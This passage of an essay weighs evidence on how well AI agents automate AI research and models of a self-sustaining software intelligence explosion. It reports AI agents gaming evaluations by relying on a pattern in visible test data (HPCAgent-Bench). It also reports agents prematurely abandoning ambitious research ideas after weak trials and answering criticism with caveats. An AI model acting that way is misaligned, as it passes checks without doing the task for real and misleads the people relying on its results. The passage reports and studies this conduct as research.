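At 1.2 billion weights, ordinary Muon was about 10 percent faster than AdamW, and Muon with Hyperball was 20 to 30 percent faster. The advantage grew with the length of training. In a single comparison at 8 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, although the researchers chose the settings of both runs by hand. A small change to Muon restored much of an advantage that had seemed to be fading, which is evidence against a hard limit of 10 percent on the speedup.

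Results for image generators also suggest that the advantage can last. *Scaling Muon for Diffusion Transformers* (2026) compared Muon and AdamW at four model sizes from 1.3 to 15 billion weights, and Muon had the lower loss through most of training at every size. But AdamW reached intermediate losses sooner in wall-clock time because each Muon step took longer.

The unit of comparison matters for language models too. In *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026), Muon won all 20 comparisons of test loss when the optimizers had the same amount of data, but AdamW was ahead on the language models when they had the same training time. Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the time. However, the models were small and used standard code, and Wen and colleagues cite evidence that a good implementation can keep the overhead below 10 percent.

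The searchers therefore missed a useful family of optimizers, which people found by thinking about what a weight matrix does. But the gain established so far is tens of percent of training compute. The human search also took a lot of effort, since it included many proposals that failed under fair testing, though nobody has counted the total. Muon is good evidence that Lion's search space was too narrow, but only weak evidence of a large stock of better optimizers.

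### Where past efficiency gains came from

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) looked beyond optimizers to algorithmic progress more broadly. They started from an estimate by Ho and colleagues (2024), based on hundreds of language models, that better algorithms made pre-training about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, a doubling roughly every nine months. The 22,000 figure is disputed, and Gundlach and colleagues cite an argument by Whitfill that correcting for bias in the data might reduce it about tenfold.

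To find out where the gains came from, Gundlach and colleagues removed modern components from a small language model one at a time and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most removals raised the compute needed by less than a factor of 2. All the changes they tested, including the move away from an older type of network, together reduced compute by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate gains gives a factor of 21.7, so the improvements partly overlapped.

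They then tested whether the gains depended on scale. The older network was an LSTM, which reads text one token at a time and was standard before the transformer arrived in 2017. The transformer, the basis of today's language models, is built around attention. Gundlach and colleagues trained both types at several sizes and fitted a curve to each. If the part of the loss that training can remove falls as C^(−α) for the LSTM and as C^(−β) for the transformer, the transformer's advantage in compute grows as

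C^(β/α − 1),

where C is the compute that the transformer uses. The advantage keeps growing whenever β is larger than α. In the experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly high loss and 29 times less to reach a lower one. Extended to the amounts of compute in use in 2017, the curves give a factor of about 77.

The other large change concerned how to divide compute between model size and data. An influential 2020 study had led developers to put too much of their compute into larger models. In 2022, researchers who trained a model called Chinchilla showed that data and model size should grow at the same rate. This correction, too, matters more as compute budgets grow.

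Gundlach and colleagues estimate that efficiency rose 3,360-fold by 2023. They attribute a factor of 352 to the switch to transformers and 3.7 to the better division of compute. Together these two changes account for 88 percent of the gain on a logarithmic scale, leaving a factor of about 2.6 for everything else.

These figures rest on a very long extrapolation. The largest transformer in the scaling experiments had 29 million weights, and a small error in either exponent would greatly change the result at 2023 scale, so the direction of the finding is more certain than the percentages. Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress has helped mostly at large scales. They say this undermines the usual treatment of capability as algorithmic quality multiplied by training compute, because a better algorithm may bring little until there is enough compute to use it.

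Progress in other fields looks more gradual. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Katja Grace found in 2013 that progress in chess, Go, physics simulation and two kinds of mathematical problem-solving came mostly in small steps and formed fairly smooth curves over the years. This is a fair objection to the idea that progress usually depends on a few large discoveries. In language models, however, a single large discovery can also produce a smooth curve. Training budgets for leading models grew about fourfold a year, which would have steadily increased the transformer's advantage even if nobody had found anything new.

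### Why small tests are a poor guide to the stock

When a few ideas account for most of the gains, the average result of a batch of tests can be very misleading. Suppose 100 ideas remain and their gains multiply. Ninety-eight of them improve efficiency by 2 percent each, and the other two improve it 30-fold each. Together, the 100 ideas improve efficiency about 6,300-fold. A researcher tests 20 of them at random, averages the gains on a logarithmic scale and assumes that all 100 are like the sample.

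| Large ideas in the sample | Probability | Estimated total gain |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64% | 7-fold |
| One | 32% | 160 million-fold |
| Two | 4% | more than a million billion-fold |

The researcher will most likely see a run of 2 percent gains and arrive at an estimate almost a thousand times too low. The other outcomes give estimates that are far too high. More small gains would make the researcher more confident but would not make the estimate much more accurate, unless the tests covered most of the list.

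The example assumes that testing a large improvement will reveal it, but proxy tasks can miss ideas that help only at scale. If an idea brings no gain in the test but its advantage doubles with every tenfold increase in compute, it would bring a 64-fold gain at a million times the test's compute. Small tests can also overstate an idea's value, as they did for optimizers whose early speed-ups faded in larger models.

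None of this shows that more ideas like the transformer remain to be found. The switch from LSTMs to transformers accounts for 72 percent of the reconstructed gain, so the record contains one very large find and one moderate one. If such finds arrive at random and at a steady rate, two in a period is consistent with an expected number anywhere from about 0.2 to 7. The historical record therefore leaves the number of large finds still to come almost as uncertain as the small tests do.

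## What language-model agents find on the same kinds of problem

Experiments with language-model agents come closest so far to testing a stronger searcher on the same problem. An agent here is a language model that uses tools in a loop to read a program, edit it, run an experiment and choose its next edit based on the result. Unlike a blind search, it starts with broad knowledge of published research. Most of the experiments use small training problems, where an agent can test hundreds of changes in a few days.

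### Autoresearch and plain tuning

In March 2026 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released autoresearch, which lets an agent edit the training code for a small language model. Each experiment trains the model for about five minutes on one chip, and the agent keeps a change if the loss on unseen text falls. Cunningham and Shetty report that the agent tried roughly 700 changes over two days and found about 20 that helped. Together, those changes reduced the training time needed to match GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, by about 11 percent.

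The starting point was reasonably good, since Karpathy had already worked on the program by hand. He said he had missed the agent's improvements, which included new constants for AdamW and an extra multiplier in the attention layers. The agent also tried different random seeds, which can help only by luck. Karpathy considered the gains real but did not call them novel research, and he found the agents "cagey" about open-ended ideas.

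*Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?* (Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the same gains required a language model. The researchers started nine methods from Karpathy's program and gave each 24 hours of training time on one chip, with three repeats. The classical methods could adjust only 14 settings, such as the network's depth, the batch size and several step sizes. One of them, TPE, records which settings have given good results and tries similar ones, with no information about what the settings do. The agents in the table could edit the whole program. The scores are in bits per byte, a measure of loss, so lower is better.

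| Method | What it could change | Best score | Gain over the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting program | | 0.991 | |
| Random search | 14 settings | 0.9873 | 0.004 |
| TPE | 14 settings | 0.9768 | 0.014 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5 with 0.8 billion weights | All the code | 0.9910 | 0.000 |
| Agent, Qwen3.5 with 27 billion weights | All the code | 0.9814 | 0.010 |
| Agent, Claude Opus 4.6 | All the code | 0.9770 | 0.014 |
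| Hybrid with Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 | 0.017 |

Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the best agent fell short of TPE, but the gap is 0.0002 and scores varied by about ten times as much between repeats, so the result is better described as a tie. A strong language model that could change the whole program did about as well as TPE, which adjusted 14 numbers. A gain of this size on this problem is therefore not evidence of insight.

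Stronger agents also found more. With the same start and training time, the smallest model found nothing, the middle one gained 0.010 and Opus 4.6 gained 0.014. Opus and TPE stopped at almost the same score by different routes, but neither had found everything the 14 settings could offer. The hybrid, which combines a classical method with a language model that may replace the proposed settings in 30 percent of trials, did better while searching only those settings.

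### The nanoGPT speedrun

The nanoGPT speedrun is a public competition to train a small language model to a fixed loss as fast as possible on eight chips. By April 2026, entrants had set 77 records and cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.4 minutes. Each record builds on earlier ones, so the history shows what each change added.

Cunningham and Shetty compare records set by people with those set by AI systems. Among the human records, Muon cut the time by 21 percent, from 31.4 to 24.9 minutes. Adding connections between early and late layers, an idea from 2015 image networks, cut it by another 8 percent. Four records are credited partly to AI systems. One of these systems, Hiverge, gained a little over 1 percent by replacing slow loops with faster library calls, and another, Locus, gained 0.9 percent by merging two operations on the chip. *Aster* (2026) describes a third system, which reduced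 the record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations. It changed how the program loads data from memory and removed some repeated calculations.

The gap between 21 percent and 1 percent exaggerates the difference in ability. The average record in the competition cut training time by about 4.4 percent, and Muon arrived when training still took half an hour. The AI systems started from a program that people had already made more than 20 times faster. Human records from the same months would be a fairer comparison. The type of change is more informative than the size of the gap. The three AI changes make the same calculation run faster, whereas Muon changes how the network learns and has since been used to train models with up to a trillion weights.

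A separate optimizer track excludes hardware tricks by counting training steps instead of time. Entrants may change only the optimizer, the schedules, the starting weights and some settings. In *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI company Prime Intellect ran two agents on this track for two weeks, using GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, which took about 14,000 chip-hours. Their best result was 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the human baseline.

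This 2 percent gain is a real improvement on a well-tuned starting point, in a part of AI where blind search had worked poorly. Finding it took about 580 chip-days, a fifth as many as the search for Lion, though on newer chips. Yet Prime Intellect later wrote that agents in its earlier experiments had struggled to come up with new ideas, perhaps because they focused too much on other people's submissions. The company also doubts that methods from this kind of speedrun will necessarily work in real model training.

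*NanoGPT-Bench*, by Locus's developer Intology, measured how much of the human progress on such problems agents could recover on their own. Codex, Claude Code and autoresearch recovered 9.3 percent. They used most of their compute to tune settings and rarely attempted new algorithms. Claude Code and autoresearch considered algorithmic changes more often than Codex did, but still tended to avoid implementing them.

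Agents were weaker still in 2025, when *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* (Zhao et al.) found that they struggled to reproduce known speedrun improvements even with detailed hints.

Part of the low yield comes from misread results. *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026) analysed logs from eight agent runs on the speedrun, covering 310 experiments. Only 16 percent of the results that agents took to be improvements had really beaten the best so far, but agents built on 91 percent of these supposed improvements in later experiments. An agent that builds on a false find wastes the experiments that follow, whereas in a random search each false find is a separate error. Repeating promising tests would reduce the problem, but agents would then test fewer new ideas per chip-hour.

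### Nine new targets for the same program

Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, kept Karpathy's training program but changed the measure of progress. Their team is separate from those behind Lion and DASH. They set nine targets, such as the fewest weights or the shortest training time. A candidate also had to stay below 1.05 bits per byte, which the starting program already did by a small margin. Each search could run up to 100 experiments, with ten minutes of training in each. The agents used Claude Opus 5 or GPT-6 Astra, both much newer than the models Ferreira and colleagues used.

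The table gives results with Opus 5 for four of the targets. In sequential search, the simplest agent method, the model tries one change at a time and keeps it if it helps.

| Target | Start | TPE | Sequential search | Best agent method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (millions) | 50.3 | 26.4 | 15.2 | 13.2 |
| Training memory (GiB) | 44.0 | 5.9 | 0.57 | 0.37 |
| Time to the required quality (seconds) | 600 | 510 | 210 | 210 |
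| Tokens to the required quality (millions) | 399 | 388 | 152 | 152 |

TPE tied with the best agent in the earlier test and came last in this one. It could still change only a fixed list of settings, while the agents could alter the network itself. There was also far more left to find on the new targets, like a barely picked tree in the apple-picking model. Karpathy's program is designed to reach a low loss in a fixed training time, and nobody had worked as hard on making it small or reducing its memory use.

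The agents made 32 distinct findings, of which the searches accepted 20 as improvements. One of them reduced the number of weights by storing a single block of layers and applying it eight times, in place of eight different blocks. Leaving out some details, pass number ℓ calculates

u = h + α_ℓ × Attn(h)

h ← u + β_ℓ × MLP(u),

where h is the network's current state and Attn and MLP are the two halves of the shared block. The numbers α_ℓ and β_ℓ are learned separately for each pass, so the same block can have a different strength each time.

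This idea is structural and goes well beyond tuning step sizes. But researchers were already sharing blocks this way in the late 2010s, and Chen, Ge and colleagues note that recent work on such networks also adjusts the strength of each pass. They find similar parallels for many other discoveries, although the mechanisms often differ. The agents may have been adapting ideas from their training data, which is useful but provides little evidence about ideas that nobody has published.

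Chen, Ge and colleagues also tested whether the discoveries still help in longer training. They retrained six of the winning programs for 60 minutes instead of 10. After half an hour, one matched the starting program's quality with 43 percent fewer tokens, but by the end all six were worse than the starting program. This seems to be mainly because the agents had tuned the schedule for shrinking the step size to a ten-minute run, so learning nearly stopped too early. A schedule adjusted for the longer run might have kept some of the advantage.

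A new search with one-hour training runs did better. Its agent could choose from the earlier discoveries and modify them, and it reduced the final loss from 0.9295 to 0.9112 bits per byte with the same number of weights. Some of the ideas therefore carried over, at least to training runs six times as long. But Chen, Ge and colleagues compare this result with the original program, which had not been through a similar search with one-hour runs, so it is hard to say how much the earlier discoveries contributed.

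### Who supplies the formulation

In both parts of the autoresearch story, people chose what the agents could change and what counted as better. Code evolution usually divides the work the same way. In systems such as Google's AlphaEvolve, people write an automatic test, a language model rewrites programs, and the system scores the programs with the test and feeds the better ones back to the model.

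In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared ShinkaEvolve, a pipeline of this kind, with two simpler methods. Plain sampling asks the model for many separate programs and keeps the best. Sequential sampling shows the model a random selection of its earlier programs that ran successfully and asks for new ones. They gave every method the same instructions, Gemini 2.5 models and a budget of $20 per problem, though they could afford only one ShinkaEvolve run per problem. Across nine mathematical problems, plain sampling matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four, and sequential sampling on six.

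The result resembles the success of random baselines in architecture search. In one of the problems, the uncertainty inequality, the task is to find a function that gives the lowest possible value of a bound. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods improved the known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered a larger class of functions and was easier to optimize. ShinkaEvolve and the two simple methods reached 0.3482 on the same budget, even though four searches stopping at 0.3521 had looked like strong evidence that no improvement was left.

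Changing the formulation improved the bound about 20 times as much as the searches had under the old one. This is the clearest case in the record of a narrow space that looked exhausted. But because the pipelines didn't let the models change the formulation, this case doesn't show that people must supply such changes.

Hints can also make a search look better than it is. ShinkaEvolve matched a published result on packing circles into a square in three out of three runs when its instructions included expert advice, but in one out of three when they were minimal.

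One attempt to automate the change of formulation had little success. *The Little Scientist* (Smith, 2026) used an agent that had to state a hypothesis, predict the result, run the test and explain any difference between the two results. When the agent stopped improving, a second agent proposed a new way of looking at the problem, drawing on an unrelated field. The system still wrote a program for finding short recurring patterns in DNA that scored higher than a standard tool and ran 11 times as fast.

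Smith then removed or replaced parts of the system to see which mattered. Seven of ten versions failed to beat blind sampling, which draws separate programs from the same model. The full system did worse than blind sampling while using seven to eight times as many tokens. The second agent's new perspectives had no measurable advantage over a simple control message. A minimal loop that showed the model only the problem, the required format and its last attempt performed best.

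Smith concludes that agents select and recombine what their models already contain rather than reasoning beyond it. This is a strong conclusion to draw from one task studied by one independent researcher. The results also fit a reading that is more favorable to forecasts of rapid progress. A single request to the model could produce a good program, so a better model could find more without a better search method.

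### Successive models on a fixed problem

Human and automated searches are hard to compare because they start from different places. Comparing older and newer models on the same problem avoids this difficulty. Anthropic has done this by asking models to speed up a program that trains a model. By its own figures, published in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), the speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026.

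A later model made the same code about 17 times faster again, so the earlier model clearly missed a great deal because it was a weak searcher. But the starting code was unoptimized, and according to Prime Intellect, the model in Anthropic's test trains on ordinary processors instead of AI chips. Standard techniques can make code like that far faster. Cunningham and Shetty describe an agent that made a graph calculation 142 times faster by replacing plain Python with calls to an established mathematics library.

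Frontier developers have already applied such techniques to their training programs, so there is no reason to expect another factor of 52 there. People had also applied them to the speedrun, where the agents' gains were 1 or 2 percent. Anthropic's result is good evidence that newer models can find more of the known improvements, but much weaker evidence about undiscovered ones.

Open problems in mathematics avoid this objection, because no published solution exists to copy. In September 2026 the research group Epoch AI reported results on 68 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Earlier models had solved none under a fixed budget, and GPT-6 Astra solved two. A model with a true success rate of 2 in 68 would solve none about 13 percent of the time, so one earlier model's failure to solve any could be bad luck. The same result from several models makes that less likely.

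Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao describing a similar pattern, the jump and plateau that the apple-picking model predicts. Tao said AI had helped solve about fifty Erdős problems, mostly the easiest, and about six hundred remained. He expected the next big advance in models to bring a few more within reach.

A proof is either correct or not, a program can often check it with little compute, and a correct proof stays correct. Frontier training methods have to be tested at full size, which takes a lot of compute, so a model that finds more proofs may still make little progress on them.

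### Research questions without a score

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents on questions that have no automatic score. The questions came from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when new data differ from what a model for tables of data was built to handle. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate credits for experiments. The original authors then graded its paper as conference reviewers would.

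They rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering, including large literature reviews and hundreds of experiments. The authors also found the agents' first hypotheses sensible and similar to their own early ideas.

The agents failed at testing those hypotheses. They rejected ambitious ideas after trials on small, hand-picked or artificial data, then settled for weaker ones. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to a method after five. The other dismissed six approaches within 14 hours and argued that no good method could exist, though it had 110 hours left. Automated reviewers repeatedly pointed out many of the weaknesses, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. Both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

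Weak tests of this kind can reject good ideas, just as a poor proxy task can. When an agent concludes that an approach doesn't work after one underpowered trial, the result provides almost no evidence about whether good ideas remain.

The study's evidence is limited because it covers only two questions and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers. The original researchers had also worked for months, while the agents had six days. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that some of the core team are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent, which could have influenced the design. They repeated one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different set of tools, and most of the failures recurred. They could not test Anthropic's stronger Fable 5 because Anthropic had limited the model's abilities in frontier AI research.

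Agents do better when researchers can turn the question into a score. Kirgis and colleagues list a 2026 project in which agents worked in parallel on the alignment problem of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one. The agents reportedly got better results than a limited human baseline. They could use the score to tell whether an idea had worked, while the agents in the two paper experiments had to judge that for themselves.

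### Insight or fast local search

The fullest record of how an agent searches comes from a single run, described in *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (Safdar and Saadeldin, 2026). One agent designed an image classifier over about ten weeks and 2,400 chip-hours. The network had to relate channels, which are different features of the image, and could not use attention between positions. The agent proposed about 100 changes, one at a time, and kept each only if accuracy improved.

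Accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose by 27 percentage points, 21 of them from the first change. That change added a sublayer that standard transformers already have, so most of the gain came from fixing a weak starting point. The agent accepted 15 of its first 42 changes. If the changes had been independent random draws, about 3 would have beaten every earlier result. Much of the difference is because the agent built on its earlier successes, and some of the smaller gains may be chance, since a change could be accepted after a single run.

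Progress then slowed, and the last 29 of the 42 changes brought only about one point in total. Safdar and Saadeldin next gave the agent access to published research and let it change code more freely. Changes to the code rose from 5 to 76 percent of its proposals, and its best design made 30 percent fewer errors than before. The underlying model stayed the same, so the earlier plateau came at least partly from a narrow search space. Safdar and Saadeldin caution that several conditions changed together.

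The agent had more trouble getting past a later plateau on ImageNet, where it gained 0.26 points from 18 proposals. After its best result there, it tried five variations on the same component, and all failed. It wrote in its notes several times that it should move to a fundamentally different design, but then proposed another small variation. Some techniques also had the opposite effect at larger scale. For example, blending pairs of training images lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 but raised it in a larger model on a harder dataset. The agent reconsidered its earlier choices about such techniques only after a person prompted it.

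*HPCAgent-Bench* (2026) tested agents on speeding up programs, stored every version they wrote, and found similar behaviour. The agents reached fast programs through small edits. In one task, twelve final answers relied on a pattern in the visible test data and failed when the pattern was absent, much as blind searches overfit to their proxy tasks.

On this evidence, agents are mostly fast local searchers with wide knowledge of the literature. That knowledge gives them an advantage over blind search because it lets them make structural changes, such as the shared block, that mutating one line would almost never produce. No idea reported from these experiments is comparable to Muon, which was new to the field and useful far beyond its original problem. But most of the searches lasted days and used tiny models, and few human researchers would have found Muon under those conditions either.

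The search rules may hide some of the agents' ability. Safdar and Saadeldin point out that keeping only immediate improvements amounts to greedy hill-climbing, however capable the model is. Like an evolutionary search, the agent then has trouble finding ideas that need two changes at once. They suggest reserving some experiments for bold ideas and developing several designs side by side, though they have tested neither. *Auto-Research Arena* gives little support to the second suggestion. With both models, a method that kept up to four programs did worse overall than sequential search. But each search ran only 100 experiments, which may have been too few for the extra programs to help.

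## How the evidence should change forecasts of automated AI research

Agents that mostly make fast local improvements could still speed up AI research a great deal, if many such improvements remain and testing them takes little compute. A forecast needs separate estimates of four quantities:

- the stock, or how far AI software can still improve before it reaches its limits
- the returns to research, r, which show how fast further improvements get harder to find
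- the reach of the automated researcher, or the part of the stock it could find at all
- the cost of testing an idea at full size.

A large stock of undiscovered algorithms doesn't help a researcher that can't find them, and even one that is good at finding them may have to wait months for an experiment to finish.

### When progress feeds on itself

Forethought's model, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, starts when AI systems can do all AI research and holds the amount of hardware fixed. In the simplest version, one AI system writes one research paper a month, and two papers double the efficiency of AI software, so the same hardware can then run two systems.

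The pace of progress then depends on how many papers the second doubling takes. If it takes six, the two systems need three months, and if the number triples again, four systems need 4.5 months for the next 18 papers, so progress slows down. If the second doubling takes only three papers, the two systems finish in 1.5 months. If the number of papers keeps growing by half with each doubling, every doubling takes 75 percent as long as the one before. All the doublings, including the first, would then take 2 / (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, though real software would reach some limit before completing them.

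In general, cumulative research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r) for software to double. The workforce has doubled by then too, so each doubling takes

2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the last. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the one before, and if r is 3, it takes 63 percent as long. Progress can still be fast when r is below 1. With r at 0.7 and a first doubling that takes a month, software improves about 30-fold in a little under a year.

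Forethought estimates r by comparing how fast efficiency has grown in a field with how fast its research effort has grown. Most of the figures come from analyses by Epoch AI.

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Image recognition | 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) |
| Reinforcement learning, measured by the data needed | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logical formulas | 3.5 |
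| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The last figure is the roughest estimate. The median algorithm improved by 28 percent a year on large problems, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7 percent a year.

Bloom and colleagues' finding that research productivity is falling is compatible with values of r above 1, because any finite r means that each doubling takes more research than the last. Their best-known example is computer chips. Forethought cites estimates of r of about 7 for computing hardware and 5 for AI chips, though it suspects that both are somewhat high. Chips did not design their successors, so a high r could not produce an acceleration by itself. For AI, acceleration depends on whether improvements add to the research workforce faster than further improvements get harder to find.

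Forethought's best guess for AI software is between 1 and 4, or between 0.5 and 2 if hardware stops growing. A second study, Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), by Davidson and Tom Houlden, adjusts the image-recognition estimate step by step.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate, from image recognition | 1.4 |
| More efficient training also allows more capable models | 2.8 |
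| Improvements after pre-training, such as fine-tuning and prompting | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No new, larger scales of hardware to find algorithms for | 1.7 |
| Software moves closer to its limits by 2030 | 1.2 |

The final range for r is 0.4 to 3.6, and most of the steps used to reach it are informed guesses. For example, the study cuts r from 4 to 3 because compute for experiments stops growing. The cut is this small partly because growing compute has not increased the number of full-sized experiments that laboratories can run. The study's own model gives thinking and compute equal weight, which could justify cutting r by half instead. The remaining steps would then bring r to about 0.8, and progress would slow down rather than speed up.

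### How far software is from its limits

r cannot stay above 1 forever. Davidson and Houlden assume that it falls steadily as software improves and reaches zero at the "effective limits", where no further gain is possible. If r starts at 1.2, it falls below 1 after software has covered a sixth of the distance to those limits. How long an acceleration lasts therefore depends on that distance.

Davidson and Houlden estimate how much more efficient AI training could become by comparing it with human learning. A person's brain performs roughly 10^24 operations while the person grows up and becomes an expert. Davidson and Houlden assume that training the first fully automated AI researcher will take 10^28 operations, so a learning method as efficient as the brain's would need 10,000 times less computation. Because both numbers are uncertain, they use a range of 100 to a million times less.

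They then argue that the brain is far from optimal. It has about 10^14 connections but takes in only about 10^9 pieces of data in 30 years, if it takes in one per second. The Chinchilla study's rule is about 20 tokens per weight, and by that standard the brain is severely undertrained. If the rule applied to brains, correcting the imbalance could save a further factor of 10 to 100,000. Experts also spend much of their lives learning things unrelated to their field, often from poor explanations. The brain's signals travel slowly, and it can't reuse the same weights in several places the way a transformer can.

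Multiplying the estimated gains gives a factor of 10^4 to 10^14 beyond human learning. Davidson and Houlden lower the top of this range to 10^10, partly because they may have counted some gains twice. Adding the gap between AI and the brain puts the limits 6 to 16 factors of ten away. Forethought calls this a "massive remaining uncertainty" and notes that such gains would be much larger than any on record.

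With r starting at 1.2, progress would speed up until efficiency had risen 10-fold if the limits are 6 factors of ten away, about 70-fold if they are 11 away, and about 460-fold if they are 16 away. Using ranges for all its inputs, the study estimates a probability of about 60 percent that software improvements alone would compress at least three years of AI progress, at the recent pace from software and compute combined, into one year. The probability for at least ten years is about 20 percent.

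Human learning is good evidence that much more efficient learning is possible, but weak evidence that anyone will find the method soon. Evolution took a very long time to produce the brain. It also developed the brain's learning method and physical structure together, so the method may not work well on computer chips. Learning from little data may also save less computation than it seems to, because a learner could go over the same data many times. In the apple-picking model, human learning shows that there are more apples on the tree, but they could all be near the top.

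### Why the height of the apples matters

Models based on r usually treat a more capable AI system as equivalent to a larger number of ordinary ones. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) objects that on this assumption a large enough crowd of first-year students could do better AI research than a leading scientist. Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model avoids the problem by limiting how high each agent can reach, however many copies run.

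In the dynamic version, each period is a new generation of AI models. The agents pick every apple up to their height λ, and people pick a growing share of the rest. The height of the next generation is

λ_next = β × (a − ā),

where a is the share of all apples picked so far and ā is the share that people had to pick before the first useful robot could exist. β is the height gained per apple, which is different from the β in Jones's equation. Each taller generation brings a single jump in progress, as its agents pick the apples that have just come within reach. If height stopped growing, later generations would find nothing new, and neither would more copies of the same agent.

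Cunningham and Shetty conclude that self-improvement sustains itself only if

f(λ)β > 1,

where f(λ) is the density of apples at the robot's current height. Each increase in height has to bring enough new apples to produce a larger increase in the next generation. But the agents gain nothing from apples that people have already picked. If people have picked a share h of the apples at that height, the model's own equations give the stricter condition (1 − h)f(λ)β > 1.

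Suppose people have picked half the apples above the robot, β is 1 and the robot has just grown by 0.010. If the tree has a density of 3 at this height, the newly reachable strip holds 3 × 0.010 × 0.5 = 0.015 unpicked apples. The robot therefore grows by 0.015, 0.0225 and 0.034 over the next three generations. Growth keeps speeding up until the robot reaches a part of the tree where apples are sparser.

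On a tree with a density of 1.5, the same strip holds only 0.0075 unpicked apples. The robot then grows by 0.0075, 0.0056, 0.0042 and so on, adding at most 0.030 in total. This tree would pass the simpler test, since 1.5 × 1 is above 1, but it fails once we leave out the apples people have picked.

Self-improvement could continue or stall with the same total number of undiscovered algorithms. So a forecaster who is sure that the stock is large, for example because of the argument from human learning, still doesn't know which would happen.

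The size of the current jump is also uncertain. Cunningham and Shetty estimate in one place that agents could add the equivalent of about a week of professional work to a frontier algorithm in March 2026. In another they put it at around a month, which they say comes from a very loose reading of the evidence. Repeated runs don't add up to proportionally more progress, because a second run of the same agent mostly finds what the first one found. Even an exact figure would describe only the discoveries within agents' current reach, whereas the condition depends on those just beyond it.

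Tadepalli argues that this model is also incomplete, because it treats AI labour as abundant. In Tadepalli's model, progress needs both growing capability (the share of research tasks that AI can do) and growing efficiency (the research done per unit of compute). Each has its own version of r, and both must be above 1 for the acceleration to last. The estimates are 3.45 for capability (range 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (range 0.45 to 2.52).

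An acceleration followed in 49 percent of the simulations, and efficiency was the weaker of the two in 80 percent of them. The result depends heavily on how fast efficiency has been improving. No simulation with a rate in the slowest fifth led to an acceleration, compared with 85 percent of those with a rate in the fastest fifth.

These numbers suggest that reach will not be the main obstacle. But the capability estimate comes from METR's time horizon, which is how long humans take on tasks that an AI model completes half the time. METR's tasks have known solutions and completion times, so they may reveal little about a model's chance of finding something like Muon.

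### Whether thinking can replace experiments

Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute that experiments need. Whitfill and Wu (2025) make this the central question in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* Better thinking can partly replace experiments, since a good researcher designs them well and runs fewer useless ones. But eventually someone has to train a large model to see whether an idea works.

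They use the elasticity of substitution, σ, to measure how easily one input replaces the other. Their conditions for an explosion on fixed hardware, rewritten in terms of r, are as follows.

| Thinking and compute | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Replace each other easily (σ above 1) | r above 1 |
| Intermediate case (σ equal to 1) | r times the weight of thinking above 1 |
| Needed together (σ below 1) | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

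The third condition is very demanding, because it would produce an explosion even with a constant number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu consider it fairly implausible. So if σ is below 1, fixed hardware probably prevents an explosion, however capable the automated researchers are.

The estimate of σ is based on how strongly OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek shifted from staff to compute between 2014 and 2024, as compute became much cheaper relative to wages. The estimate is 2.58, which means that compute and staff replace each other easily.

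They then counted the number of near-full-sized experiments instead of raw compute. Each experiment took more compute as models grew. The estimate fell to −0.10, which is impossible in the model but statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a value of zero means that extra thinking adds nothing without extra experiments.

The data can't be used to tell which of the two versions is right. There are only 27 observations, and because research compute was not public, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always a third of training compute. This assumption holds constant the number of full-sized experiments that a company could run, which has to be measured to test the second version. They acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed over time.

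Forethought is more optimistic, partly because OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from experiments that used less than a thousandth of the compute. However, some optimizers lost much of their advantage in larger models, so small experiments can mislead. Whitfill and Wu also point out that being able to extrapolate from experiments a thousand times smaller would not change the conditions in the table. This ability would speed up research by a fixed factor, but a lasting acceleration would require AI systems to keep getting better at extrapolating.

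Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill argued in 2025 that the debate needs experiments more than further modelling. Existing estimates of r rely on weak substitutes for research effort, such as counts of published papers. They also estimate that compute has about two-thirds of the weight in AI research. In the intermediate case, this means r would have to be above 3 rather than 1, and their central estimates are lower than that. They propose randomly assigning compute budgets to researchers to measure how much progress each budget allows, and testing how well methods from small training runs carry over to large ones.

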